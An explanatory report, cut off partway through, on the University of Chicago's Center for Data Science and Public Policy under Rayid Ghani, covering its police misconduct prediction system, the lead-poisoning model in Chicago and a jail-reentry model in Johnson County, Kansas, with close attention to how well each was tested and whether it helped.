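# The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago under Rayid Ghani

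## What was the center, who ran it and how did its projects work?

The Center for Data Science and Public Policy (DSaPP) was a University of Chicago group that built predictive models with governments and nonprofits. Many of its models ranked people, homes or facilities by their risk of a bad outcome, so that an agency with few inspectors or counselors could decide where to send them first. Rayid Ghani, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, directed the center until he left for Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. Several of its best-known projects began in the Data Science for Social Good fellowship (DSSG), a summer program started in 2013 in which trainees built prototypes for public bodies and nonprofits.

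For such a group, success could mean that a model predicts well on past data, that an agency uses it, or that it measurably improves people's lives. A model can predict well without ever being used, and an agency can use one every day without anyone knowing whether it helps. Evidence of improvement in people's lives is by far the hardest to get.

### From the campaign to the university

Ghani finished a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, then spent ten years at Accenture Technology Labs, where he studied consumer behavior. He rose to direct the analytics research group there, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department. In July 2011 he joined the Obama re-election campaign and applied similar methods to voters, using social media and survey data to tailor appeals for donations and voter registration.

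Ghani came to Chicago in April 2013, as UChicago News reported in *Rayid Ghani, Obama campaign chief data scientist, joins UChicago*. His first post there was as chief data scientist of the Urban Center for Computation and Data, which the university had announced four months earlier. This center was separate from DSaPP and belonged to the Computation Institute, a joint venture of the university and Argonne National Laboratory. The center's first major project, according to Newswise's *Computational urban sciences center forms in the city of big data*, was to build a network of researchers who study cities, with a $600,000 grant from the National Science Foundation.

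Ghani and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, "hatched the idea" for the fellowship in March, wrote Velez, Gee and Ghani (2013), and opened applications immediately. The two had met on the campaign, according to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, which put the cost of the first summer at $1 million. The Schmidt Family Foundation paid, as Globus announced in *Eric Schmidt & Obama Chief Data Scientist Bring Data Fellowship to Chicago* (2013). Reported numbers of applicants range from 545 to 600. Most accounts give 36 fellows, but the program's announcement that November gave 40, and Data Science for Social Good's *2013 Fellows* lists 39 names. The fellows worked on 12 projects with 20 partners. They produced a set of prototypes, including one for reducing bus crowding and one for predicting cardiac arrests in hospital patients, according to Data Science for Social Good's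 *Program seeks fellows, mentors and partners*.

The center came later. It seems to have started during 2014, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact date. Daniel Diermeier became dean of the university's Harris School of Public Policy in September 2014. In *Data science meets public policy*, an article from about the end of that year, he wrote that "we have established" the center, led by Christopher Berry, an associate professor at Harris, and Ghani, a senior fellow. He also credited the center with hosting the fellowship's second summer, in 2014. Yet UChicago News' *UChicago program trains data scientists to make a difference*, written during that summer, describes the fellowship at length without mentioning a center. One senior research fellow, in a profile copied by the public database LittleSis, dated a post there from January 2014, though people do backdate such entries to the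 start of the earlier work that led to the post. No separate launch announcement has come to light.

Berry's part in running the center is also unclear. Ghani now lists himself on his website as its founder and director, and by 2018 the computer science department was referring to it as "his" center. The center began as a joint initiative of Harris and the Computation Institute. In summer 2018, Ghani joined the Department of Computer Science as a research associate professor and brought the center and the fellowship with him. Harris remained a partner.

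### Staff, teaching and money

The center said its team included data scientists, software engineers to turn research into usable code, policy experts, and project managers "who help get things done".

Joe Walsh was a doctoral student in political science at the University of Alabama when he joined the fellowship's 2013 class, and he returned in 2014 to supervise two teams. One of them, The Crimson White reported in *Student solves real world problems*, was trying to forecast enrollment for Chicago's public schools, which had misjudged the budgets of two schools by more than a million dollars each. Walsh then became a data scientist at the center and worked on its lead-poisoning and police projects. Eric Potash, a postdoctoral researcher, built the lead model with him. Adolfo De Unánue, a theoretical physicist by training, was a senior researcher. His projects covered education, health, security,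 transport and infrastructure, according to Tecnológico de Monterrey's *CV Adolfo Javier De Unanue Tiscareno* (2024). He worked on the police system with Hareem Naveed, Klaus Ackermann, Sun-Joo Lee and others. Jennifer Helsby co-wrote the 2018 paper on the jail project.

Lauren Haynes was senior project manager by 2017 and taught workshops with Walsh on how to plan a data project. Lindsay Knight, the project and development manager, told Levitt (2016), who was writing for the Harris School, that most of a university puts theory and research before practice, but "for us, practice and impact are the primary motivations." At least some of the staff seem to have kept this outlook. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) thanked the center's community for the experience behind their account of how applied machine learning works.

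Teaching ran alongside the projects. Harris and the computer science department set up a joint master's degree in computational analysis and public policy, which combined a policy curriculum with programming, databases and machine learning. Ghani taught machine learning for public policy at Chicago from 2015 to 2019. Starting in 2015, he also taught data courses for government agencies with Julia Lane and Frauke Kreuter, as he notes in *Teaching*.

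Most of the available information about money concerns the fellowship, which cost about $1.2 million a year, according to Data Science for Social Good's sponsorship page for summer 2017. Donors could also sponsor an issue area or a region for $300,000, or one project for $100,000, which is the total divided by the dozen or so projects in a summer. The $1.2 million included staff who spent the rest of the year finding projects, writing data agreements and checking data. Since the center ran the fellowship and its team did the scoping, fellowship money very probably paid for some of the center's own staff. The Schmidt foundation was the initial funder, and by the 2018 season the program was asking the public for gifts, which donors were to mark for the center. The center's own budget and a full list of its funders are not public.

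### Choosing an action and getting the records

Each summer the center's staff picked around 12 projects from more than 50 proposals and prepared them before the fellows arrived. Data Science for Social Good's *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, a guide to the method, sets out four steps: define the goal, list the actions the partner can take, find the data, and then choose the analysis. The steps were also meant to include discussion of privacy, fairness and accountability. Finding the data comes third because the staff had found that projects that start from a dataset often end in analysis nobody can act on.

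Goals tended to change during these talks. The Chicago Department of Public Health first wanted its lead inspections to find more hazards. But a hazard won't poison a child if no child ever lives in the home, so the aim became finding hazards in homes with a child at risk, and finally identifying the children most likely to be poisoned and inspecting their homes before that happened. The guide makes a similar point about regulators. An agency that sends inspectors only where violations are most likely will find violations in a larger share of its inspections, but it may do little to reduce the total number of violations, which is its real goal.

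Each project then needed a concrete action, such as inspecting a particular home or enrolling a particular student in one of three after-school programs. The action also determined the size of the task. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) describes the police version as picking the *k* officers most at risk over the next 12 months, where *k* is the number the department has the capacity to help.

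Then the team had to link the partner's records, which was often messy. A planning worksheet included a question about whether each dataset had unique identifiers that would connect it to others. For the lead project, Potash and Walsh joined records of past poisonings, home inspections, enrollment in a federal nutrition program for mothers and young children, and housing violations, with misspelled names and addresses throughout. Legal restrictions could also be an obstacle. In *Getting Ahead of Lead* (2019), a National Center for Healthy Housing webinar, Chicago health department staff recalled that past agreements had kept certain variables out of their statistical models. Their attorney helped them amend the commissioner's authority to cover "the application of data science methods".

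### Building a prototype and testing it on the past

A team of three or four fellows, under a mentor and a project manager, had about 12 weeks to build a first model. The model usually gave each person or home a risk score, a number the agency could use to rank them by their chance of a bad outcome.

An invented example shows how to judge such a score. Of 1,000 people, 50 will have the bad outcome in the coming year, and an agency can help 100 of the 1,000. The team ranks everyone by risk score and flags the top 100. A year later, 30 of those flagged have had the outcome.

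| | Had the outcome | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of people flagged who go on to have the outcome, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The 70 people wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 20 whom the model missed are false negatives. Picking 100 people at random would catch about five of the 50, so the model does six times better than chance. The highest possible precision is 50%, since only 50 people have the outcome and the model flags 100. The example's rate of about one in twenty is similar to that of lead poisoning in Chicago, where about 2,000 of the more than 40,000 children born each year would eventually test positive.

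Increasing either precision or recall usually lowers the other. If the agency found money to help 200 people and the next 100 on the list included ten more cases, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 20%. The scoping guide leaves the balance between the two to policymakers, because it depends on whether a wasted visit or a missed child is worse.

In 2016 fellows built a model for Milwaukee to identify students at risk of contact with the juvenile justice system. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data Science for Social Good is Making a Mark, Starting a Movement* reported that the existing method flagged 22,000 students and was right 54 percent of the time, while the new model flagged 12,000 and was right 66 percent of the time. If both percentages are the share of flagged students who were actually at risk, the new model cut false positives from about 10,100 to 4,100 but also correctly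 flagged about 4,000 fewer students. Which method is better depends on how many students Milwaukee could help.

All these numbers are worth little if the answers were already in the model's training data. The standard safeguard is temporal validation, which means training the model only on data from before a date and then checking its predictions for the period after it. In the invented example, the team might train on everything recorded up to the end of 2014, score all 1,000 people as they stood on that day, and count who had the outcome in 2015. Repeating this with earlier dates shows whether the result was a fluke of one year. A more common shortcut is to hold back a random sample of cases, but this can let a model learn from 2015 to "predict" 2014, which no agency could have done at the time. This is presumably one reason the guide includes a question about whether a partner's database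 overwrites old entries. If it does, nobody can reconstruct what the agency knew on a given day. The public code for the lead project, which Potash released as *lead public*, has one command for making predictions as of today and another for temporal validation.

### From prototype to the field

Most fellowship projects were meant as proofs of concept, and the center continued only some of them. One was the lead-poisoning project, which began in the summer of 2014 and later became year-round work at the center. In March 2016, city inspectors were about to start visiting 30 homes a month, chosen by the model, for a year. A federal housing grant of $3.5 million to the health department would subsidize some of the repairs. The partner needed inspectors and money to act on the list of addresses that the center could supply.

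Unlike past data, a field test of this kind can show whether the predictions hold up on new cases and whether acting on them does any good. Precision and recall don't measure that benefit and can mislead. If an inspector removes the lead from a home and the child who lives there stays healthy, the child looks like a false positive in the records. In the invented example, if help worked for 10 of the 30 people correctly flagged, the year's bad outcomes would fall from 50 to 40, but the agency would see only the 40. To know that there would otherwise have been 50, someone has to compare the people who got help with similar people who did not.

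The last step, handing the system over, took longer than a summer. Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) reported in *Tech Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* that by early 2018 the team had spent two years working with police departments on its system for flagging officers at risk. Ackermann, Walsh and colleagues (2018) complained in *Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* that research in the field gives deployment relatively little attention, although a model benefits no one unless it is deployed effectively. Knight had wanted every project to be one that partners could apply themselves and other users could adopt. By summer 2018 two projects had come close. The police system was running in Charlotte and Nashville, and a company had licensed it for wider distribution. Software for pediatricians' health records could draw on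 the lead-poisoning model's scores.

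## Did its system for predicting police misconduct work?

In a test on past records from Charlotte, North Carolina, the center's model was slightly better than the police department's old rules at identifying officers who would get into trouble, and it raised far fewer false alarms. Police in Charlotte and Nashville later used it, but nobody has shown that it reduced misconduct.

The Charlotte-Mecklenburg police had been looking since summer 2014 for ways to improve their early intervention system, which flags officers who may need training, counseling or other help before something goes wrong. In April 2015 the department teamed up with the University of Chicago under the Police Data Initiative, which the Obama White House started after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The fellowship took up the project that summer, and the center continued it.

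### The rules Charlotte wanted to replace

Charlotte's existing system dated from 2005, and several other departments had adopted it. It flagged officers who passed a fixed count, such as three uses of force within 90 days or two accidents within 180 days. A supervisor then decided whether to act.

The project's main paper, *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016), by Carton, Helsby and colleagues, described several faults in such rules. The thresholds were the same for an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area as for one who worked mornings in the business district. Officers knew the thresholds and could stay under them by not taking an action or not reporting it. A flag was also either on or off, so the department couldn't rank the flagged officers and start with the worst. Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues reported in *Human Lessons Learned Implementing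 Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (2018) that the system was at one point flagging nearly two-thirds of the force each year. Ghani complained in MPR News' *MPD is looking for a new early intervention program* (2021) that such a system is "basically a late warning", because an officer has to do several bad things to set it off.

### What the model learned from

The department gave the team almost all of its records on officers and their work, with names removed. They included 14 million dispatches, 1.6 million traffic stops, 350,000 arrests and 20,000 internal affairs records, as well as details of officers' training and second jobs. From these and public data on neighborhoods, the team built 432 features, which are facts about each officer that a model can use. Some were counts, while others measured a sudden rise in arrests or compared an officer with others on the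 same beat. The team also tracked stressful calls, such as those involving suicides or young children, and included the old system's flags. The best model was a random forest, which combined the answers of 50 decision trees, each built on random parts of the data.

The team built the model to predict which officers would have an adverse incident in the next year. The department opens an internal affairs record when, for example, someone complains about an officer or an officer uses force, crashes a car or gets hurt. The team counted an event as an adverse incident if internal affairs sustained the complaint, found the accident or injury preventable, or ruled the force, chase or search unjustified. It left out some minor violations, such as misuse of sick leave, but counted a preventable car accident the same as an unjustified shooting.

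The model therefore learned to predict internal affairs rulings, which aren't the same as what officers did. Carton and colleagues acknowledged that departments may screen out complaints, that officers sometimes fail to record events, and that almost no cases go to an outside agency. Ghani told MPR News that in the extreme case, where a corrupt internal affairs office calls everything justified, the model has no examples of unjustified force to learn from.

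A later study of Chicago's police, *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), suggests how much bad rulings on complaints can weaken predictions. The researchers were linked to the university's Crime Lab, a separate group from the center. From 2017 investigators upheld a much larger share of complaints, probably because body cameras and an overhaul of the investigating agency had improved their work. The researchers trained one model on the older records and one on the newer, then compared the officers each would have flagged in 2017. Of those whom only the newer model flagged, 22.1% went on to commit recorded misconduct, against 6% of those whom only the older model flagged. The older records had hidden many high-risk officers, but even that 6% was twice the average rate, so the model trained on them still had some predictive value.

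In Charlotte, the best predictors were an officer's past internal affairs findings, so the new model also relied partly on officers having already been in trouble. Stress seemed to matter too. Joe Walsh of the center told WFAE's *Big Data And Bad Cops* (2016), a local radio series, that officers who had recently been on more suicide calls, or more domestic violence calls involving children, were more likely to have an adverse incident. Walsh suggested that dispatchers could spare such officers by sending someone slightly farther away. The link between these calls and adverse incidents was only a correlation, and the team had not tested whether changing assignments would help.

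The team also tried to predict which dispatches would go wrong. Only about one in 10,000 did, so the researchers used a sample in which the rate was one in ten. They warned that the model's accuracy on this sample wouldn't hold in real use. Its predictions depended almost entirely on details of the call. Without them, the model did no better than chance, even though it still had the officers' histories. Ranking officers by risk over a year may still be useful, but it can miss much of what makes a particular encounter go badly.

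### What the 2016 test found

The team used temporal validation on several years of records and compared the model's predictions with what the old rules would have flagged. The counts in the 2016 paper cover 1,509 officers, 83 of whom had an adverse incident.

| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and had an incident | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged but had none | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged but had an incident | 40 | 35 |
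| Not flagged and had none | 802 | 999 |
| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |

The old rules flagged 44% of the officers and caught 52% of those who had incidents, only a little better than choosing officers at random. The new model flagged 31% and caught 58%. It caught five more officers who had incidents, even though flagging fewer people usually means missing more of them. A gain of five could be luck, but the model also produced 197 fewer false positives, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

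Even so, nine in ten of the 475 officers the new model flagged had no incident, and no department could give that many officers individual help. The model's accuracy for the highest-ranked officers matters more. *Aequitas* (2018), a paper on the center's software for auditing models, covers a police model whose data and launch date match Charlotte's. Of the 100 officers that model ranked highest, 28 had an adverse incident. Carton and colleagues estimate that 8 to 9% of officers have one in a given year, so the top 100 were roughly three times as likely to have one as officers in general.

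The same audit found that the model's flags were wrong more often for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for Black officers. These findings call for some caution because the last lines of the police audit repeat the exact numbers from the paper's section on a criminal justice project.

### Why other papers give different gains

Papers and articles on the Charlotte work report very different improvements over the old rules. *Early Intervention Systems* (Helsby, Carton and colleagues, 2018) gives the highest figure for officers correctly flagged. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019), a report that included the project among its success stories, gives the largest reduction in false positives.

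| Source | Increase in officers correctly flagged | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 12% | 32% |
| Helsby and colleagues | 75% | 20% |
| *Aequitas* | 10–15% | 40% |
| *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* | 10–20% | 50–60% |

No published account reconciles these numbers. Part of the difference probably comes from the cutoff. A department that flags more officers will catch more of the real cases and reduce false positives by less, and Helsby and colleagues' figures differ from the 2016 ones in that direction. But the cutoff can't easily explain a gain of 75%. The old rules caught 43 officers in the 2016 test, so a 75% gain would mean catching about 75 of the 83, or 90%. Helsby and colleagues very likely used a different group of officers, different years or a version of the old system that did worse. They called their results preliminary. Their article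 first appeared in March 2017, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021), so the 75% doesn't represent a later improvement to the model.

The data also changed. The 2016 paper used records up to mid-2015, while the model in *Aequitas* was chosen on data from 2009 to 2016. As the launch approached, Naveed and colleagues found that they had been evaluating models on some officers from neighboring departments, which shared Charlotte's computer system but not its internal affairs office, so these officers could never have had an adverse incident in the data. The team said most of the errors it found had made the system look worse than it was.

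The 2016 figures are the easiest to check, because Carton and colleagues gave the counts behind them. They are also among the more modest. But the paper contains mistakes. For example, its introduction describes the 32% drop as a drop in false negatives, when the counts show that it was in false positives.

### In use in Charlotte and Nashville

Nashville was generating risk scores with the system by 2016. Charlotte put it into use in November 2017, after a pilot that tested its predictions on new cases. *Aequitas* calls the pilot successful but gives no figures from it. Both departments ran the same code base, although their records were organized differently.

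Charlotte paid the center to turn the prototype into a working system, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's slide presentation *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)*. The model ran every day on the department's own servers and ranked all its officers. A captain in the professional standards office reviewed the top 5% and either dismissed each case or sent an alert to the officer's direct supervisor. "I apply some reason to it," Mark Santaniello, the captain at the time, said of this review in Bloomberg's *Cities Turn to Software to Predict When Police Will Go Rogue* (2020). After an alert, the supervisor assessed the officer and recommended what to do, and the officer's chain of command had to approve the recommendation.

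The team made several changes to suit the people who would use the list. It showed ranks instead of risk scores, since a supervisor could mistake a score for a probability. It stopped the system from flagging officers who had just had a review, because a daily run could otherwise flag the same person repeatedly for the same risk. At the department's request, it added a list of officers whose rank had jumped.

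The system was meant to learn from supervisors who disagreed with the model. If a supervisor declined to act on a flag and the officer had no incident, the system would give that supervisor's judgment more weight and the model's less. But most flagged officers never have an incident, so a supervisor who dismissed every flag would usually be right and would gain weight. Naveed and colleagues also wanted to record supervisors' mistakes, which would at least make it possible to see who dismissed flags routinely.

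Many officers distrusted the project from the start. The White House had announced it together with a separate effort to publish police data, and officers thought the center would make their home addresses public. The center's staff went to Charlotte, rode along on patrols and met with a focus group that included critics of the project. The officers suggested using suicide calls, which were one of the better predictors. By 2020 the head of the local Fraternal Order of Police told Bloomberg that "the trust issue is always there", but that most officers seemed to favor the program.

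Nashville's main problem was that its model at first predicted any adverse finding, including minor uniform violations. The department soon saw that the list had too many officers who went on to break small rules and too few who did something serious. The team retrained the model to predict incidents bad enough to lead to dismissal or a suspension of several days. Nashville started with lists of 100 names a couple of times a year and was moving toward shorter, weekly lists.

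### Did misconduct fall?

No study has found that the system reduced incidents. Ghani told Bloomberg in 2020 that the team had never managed to link the system's use to a drop in complaints or misconduct, and that its impact could be modest at best.

Naveed and colleagues planned to test whether the system worked by comparing officers just inside the top 5% with those just outside it. The two groups would be nearly the same except that only the first would get a review, so a later difference in incidents would probably be due to the review and whatever help followed. No results from this comparison are known. Charlotte had about 1,900 officers, so few would have been close to the cutoff, and collecting enough cases might have taken years.

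Bloomberg reported that the system in Nashville had flagged officers 367 times since 2016, and that about half of them received a complaint within the next year. Almost 70 were eventually suspended, and four resigned or lost their jobs. These figures suggest that the system flagged many officers with real problems, but they don't show how well it predicted misconduct, because there are no rates for other officers to compare them with. They also don't show whether the flags helped. If an officer was correctly flagged and then got help that worked, there could be no later complaint, and the flag would look like a mistake.

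Charlotte was still using its system in July 2020, though Ghani no longer took part in daily operations. By then, Nashville had agreed to pay a company $455,000 over three years for a commercial version and was about to launch it. It is unclear whether Charlotte still uses its system.

### The license to Benchmark Analytics

In 2018, the university licensed the center's technology to Benchmark Analytics, a Chicago firm led by Ron Huberman, a former police officer who had also run the city's transit system and public schools. Ghani worked on the license with the university's commercialization office, according to the Polsky Center's *UChicago Alums, Researchers Develop Evidence-Based Police Force Management and Early Intervention System*. Benchmark sold its product as First Sign.

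Huberman (2018) wrote to the police of San Luis, Arizona, that Benchmark was partly owned by the university and was the "exclusive licensee and sole distributor" of the center's model. The letter was meant to confirm that Benchmark was the only possible supplier, which can let a public agency buy without competing bids. But Carton and colleagues had already put their code online for any department to build on.

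An owner can publish code and also sell a company special rights to it. A department that downloads the code still has to connect its records, train a model and build screens for supervisors. Huberman's letter refers to copyrighted "predictive models", which could mean something more than the public code. The terms of the license don't seem to be public, so it is unclear exactly what it covers.

Benchmark changed the model for First Sign and kept its changes private. Outsiders could inspect the original code but not the product that cities were buying, and the Charlotte tests don't apply to that product. Ghani had no part in the changes and told Bloomberg he was "very uncomfortable" with the company's statement that First Sign was based on the center's software.

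Benchmark planned to pool data from many cities in one general model and adapt it slightly for each client. Stoddard and colleagues left open whether a model built in one city would work in another. De Unánue, who had worked on the police system, and Sobrino argue that it won't, because a model depends on the organization whose records and decisions shaped it. The center's experience is at least consistent with this, since the center reused its Charlotte code in Nashville but had to change the prediction target. Some of Benchmark's clients were far from using predictions. In 2020 the police in Evanston, Illinois, were using the company's software only to digitize their reports.

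Buying such a system can be slow. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, Minneapolis's police chief named Benchmark as part of his reform plans, but the deal stalled when its funding fell through. In October 2021, the city was preparing to look for a system again. By 2026, Benchmark's website listed Minneapolis among its contracts.

Chicago has also hired the company. A federal court order requires the city to have an early intervention system. WTTW News' *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026) reported in June that the city had signed a one-year contract for $1.2 million in November 2024 and extended it for another $1.5 million. The procurement department said it had no records of competing proposals, or of a decision not to seek any. The police expect to launch the system by the end of June 2027.

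Chicago had already had a system for predicting police misconduct, which the Crime Lab built at no cost to the city. It could have gone citywide in May 2021, but police leaders moved the staff assigned to run it to patrol during a surge in crime. The city later scrapped the system, and a better model would not have prevented that.

### Would a count of complaints do?

The center compared its model with rules that did little better than chance, so it is hard to know how much of the gain required machine learning. Stoddard and colleagues made a tougher comparison in the Crime Lab's 2024 study. They ranked Chicago's officers by the number of complaints they had received in the past two years, whether or not investigators had upheld them, and flagged the top 5%. They then flagged the top 5% as ranked by a machine-learning model that used far more data.

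The machine-learning model caught 22% of the officers who committed on-duty misconduct in the next two years. The simple count caught about a quarter fewer (roughly 16 to 17%). For off-duty misconduct, the gap was about 30%. The researchers estimated that the count would cost around $500,000 to set up, compared with up to $5 million for machine learning. If training reduced misconduct by 20%, as they assumed based on an earlier experiment, a department of Chicago's size that used complaint counts to flag 2% of its officers would recover that system's cost within a year. Machine learning would pay for itself only under more demanding conditions, including at least five years of use.

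The simple count looks even better for small departments, which have fewer officers for a model to learn from. The drawback is that it might penalize officers for being busy. The researchers checked their machine-learning model for this problem by adjusting its scores for arrests, other activity and assignments. Of the officers it had flagged for on-duty risk, 70% stayed on the list. They didn't show that the same holds for the simple count.

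These results are from Chicago, and the center's model might have outperformed a complaint count by more in Charlotte. But a department with no system could start by counting complaints and spend the money it saves on training and counseling, which are necessary for either method to prevent misconduct.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Chicago Booth Review that it was encouraging to see departments try systems for predicting misconduct, but that officers deserve the same protection from unfair algorithms as everyone else. He said decisions should be "subject to human review". Charlotte's procedure included human review, but everyone who took part worked for the department. In Bloomberg's article, Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studies police technology, asked whether anyone outside the department would ever learn that an officer who killed someone had been near the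 top of the list. Ghani has suggested making the alerts public.

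## What did its health and jail projects achieve?

The center's lead-poisoning model in Chicago and its jail model in Johnson County, Kansas, predicted better than simpler methods when tested on past data, and public agencies used both to decide whom to contact. In Chicago, this led to only 27 home inspections, and nobody has published evidence that the inspections prevented any poisonings. In Johnson County, a randomized trial showed that outreach got more high-risk people into mental health care, but did not show that it kept them out of jail.

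### Why Chicago's inspections came too late

When a child in Chicago has a high blood lead level, the health department sends an inspector to the home and works with the owner to remove any lead hazards. The department can't force an owner to act before a child living there tests positive. By then, doctors have no treatment that reverses the effects of lead on the child's brain. "All you can do is try to stop it from getting worse," Potash told Levitt. The inspection mainly protects children who live there later.

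Children's lead levels rise once they start to crawl and put things in their mouths, and peak at about age two. Repairs in Chicago took ten months on average, so to prevent poisoning, the city would need to find a dangerous home before a child was born or soon after.

Potash, Brew and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* that inspecting all 197,157 old buildings would take the department 76 years and cost $98 million, before any repairs. Only about one child in 20 would later test positive, so at the planned 30 inspections a month, choosing homes at random would reach 18 of about 2,000 such children in a year, while a perfect list would reach 360.

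### From blood tests to a ranked list

For the 2015 model, the team had 2.5 million blood test results from about a million children, dating from 1993 to 2013, and 120,000 home inspection records. It added public data on each building's age, condition and value, and census figures on education, poverty and health insurance. Only about 20% of the addresses on the blood tests matched the city's list exactly, but after cleaning the addresses, the team could match 96%.

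It used these records to calculate, for example, how many children at an address had tested high in the past three years and how often inspectors had found hazards nearby. The model turned these figures into risk scores for ranking children or their homes. Details about the particular address greatly improved the predictions. The worst areas had more homes than the city could inspect, so a map of past cases wasn't enough.

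The team used temporal validation, but the 2015 paper used only random choice as a baseline. That is a low standard because a health department could at least start with the oldest homes in the poorest areas.

Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020) ran a tougher test in *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, comparing the center's updated model with a regression, a simpler statistical formula that researchers had developed in North Carolina. The regression used the age of the housing, the neighborhood, and the income and racial makeup of the census tract. The center's model was a random forest with more than 1,000 predictors.

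The test group was 6,812 children born in 2013 whose families were in the federal nutrition program for mothers and young children. The models could use only information from before 2014, and the researchers then checked the children's blood tests through 2018. Of the 5,549 children with a result, 271 (4.9%) had at least 6 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, which the study defined as a high level.

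| Children flagged | Precision, center's model | Precision, regression | Recall, center's model | Recall, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Top 20% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% | 38.4% |

In the top 5%, the center's model identified about 44 of the 271 children, compared with about 22 for the regression and about 14 expected from random choice. The model's advantage shrank as the list grew. At 20%, it was small enough to be due to chance, and the list still missed more than half of the cases.

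The gain may come more from the data than from machine learning. In 2015 the team found that a regression did about as well as a random forest when both used all the data, but in the 2020 comparison the regression used only a few facts. A department with good records might therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler model.

Precision also fell as lead poisoning became rarer. Among children born in 2010, 8.5% had high lead levels, and the model's precision in the top 5% was 22.5%. Recall was more stable, so the model still found a similar share of the cases.

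### The children without blood tests

In Medical Xpress' *Machine learning models identify kids at risk of lead poisoning* (2020), a reprint of a Carnegie Mellon press release, Ghani said that Black and Hispanic children are less likely than white children to have their blood tested. This gives the city a reason to use a model, which can estimate the lead risk of a baby who has never been tested. But the model learns from past tests, so a building where poisoned children were never tested can look safer than it is.

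Missing tests also affect the evaluation. About 18.5% of the children in the 2020 test group had no later blood result, and both models had given these children lower scores on average. The children may have been safer, or missing tests may have made their homes look safer. The model's advantage remained when the researchers tried a range of assumptions about the missing results. Hispanic children in this group were more likely than others to have a result, so Ghani's point about testing may not apply to every group of families.

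An independent study, *Hidden hazards and screening policy*, estimated that 5,819 untested Illinois children had at least 5 micrograms, on top of 18,101 detected cases. That would mean testing missed about one case in four. Most of the missed children should have been tested under the existing rules.

The press release also said the model identified children "equitably". In the study, however, recall was higher for Black children, and the model also wrongly flagged more of those without high lead levels. Potash and colleagues argued that this could benefit Black children, since a flag leads to an offer of help rather than punishment.

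### 478 offers and 27 inspections

The pilot began in October 2016, seven months later than the city had planned. For a year, the health department sent letters to families with high-risk babies under 12 months old and then phoned them to offer an inspection. It made offers to 478 households but completed only 27 inspections, fewer than it had planned for a single month. By comparison, 58% of families accepted an inspection after their child had tested high. The department also worked with ideas42, a behavioral design group, to improve its letters. The response rate rose by 50%, but only to about 2%, according to the National Center for Healthy Housing webinar.

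Inspectors found lead paint hazards in 20 of the 27 homes (74%), compared with the researchers' estimate of 57% for the wider group. In *Projects, Tools, and Impact*, Ghani credits the Chicago work with "improved detection rates". The claim holds for predictions on past data, but 27 homes are too few to establish it for inspections. Finding more hazards also doesn't necessarily prevent more poisonings, since hazards are far more common than high lead levels.

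No published study has followed the children in the 27 homes. Such a study could have shown little, because if 15% of the children would otherwise have had high lead levels, that is only about four children. The benefit of repairs is also uncertain. Potash and colleagues cited a trial in Cincinnati in which work on homes didn't significantly reduce children's lead levels overall, though it did among Black children, who were at higher risk. Repairs can also spread lead dust. In the Chicago records the team examined in 2015, 9.3% of children had a rise in lead levels of at least 5 micrograms after work on their homes.

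The other plan was to show risk scores to doctors. With a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the city worked with AllianceChicago, a network of community health centers, on software that would score pregnant women and babies during routine visits. A clinic could then ask the health department to inspect a high-risk home.

Accounts differ on how far this got. In a talk after the police system's launch in November 2017, Ghani said one hospital system's records were already flagging pregnant patients, according to Stanford Medicine. But Borfitz (2019), in *Turning Primary Care EHRs Into Public Health Assets*, reported that AllianceChicago had tried its tool only on test patients' data. The hospital system may have been a separate partner. In September 2020, Carnegie Mellon University announced that the city had implemented a program based on the model and that hospitals were doing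 the same. No figures have come out on how many patients were scored, how many homes the city inspected as a result, or whether any child's lead level was lower.

It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model. ICAAP's *All Children in Chicago Are at Risk for Lead Poisoning* (2026), a flyer from the state's pediatricians, says that a nurse and an inspector visit after a child tests positive. This is the same process as before the model, though the city could still be using risk scores alongside it.

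### Predicting who would return to jail in Kansas

Johnson County, in the suburbs of Kansas City, joined the fellowship in 2016 through the Obama White House's Data-Driven Justice Initiative. Its jail, ambulance and mental health services rarely shared records, and a caseworker might not learn that a client was in jail. The team linked the three sets of records, which covered 127,000 people. About 12,000 of them appeared in more than one set. To protect privacy, the project replaced names and Social Security numbers with codes before linking the records, but this made records with misspellings harder to match.

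In *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (2017, final version 2018), Salomon, Bauman and colleagues studied people who had used the county's mental health center and had been in its jail. The county could help 200 of them a year, so the team built a model to pick the 200 most likely to go to jail in the next 12 months. The team chose the model based on results from 2011 to 2014 and held back 2015 for the final test.

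Of the 200 people the model ranked highest, 102 (51%) went to jail in 2015. Choosing 200 people who had been in jail the year before would have given 40%, and a rule that also used the average time between a person's contacts with public services gave 42%. The people the model correctly flagged spent a total of 6,762 days in jail that year, 37% more than those flagged by the better of these two rules, so outreach to them could have prevented more jail time.

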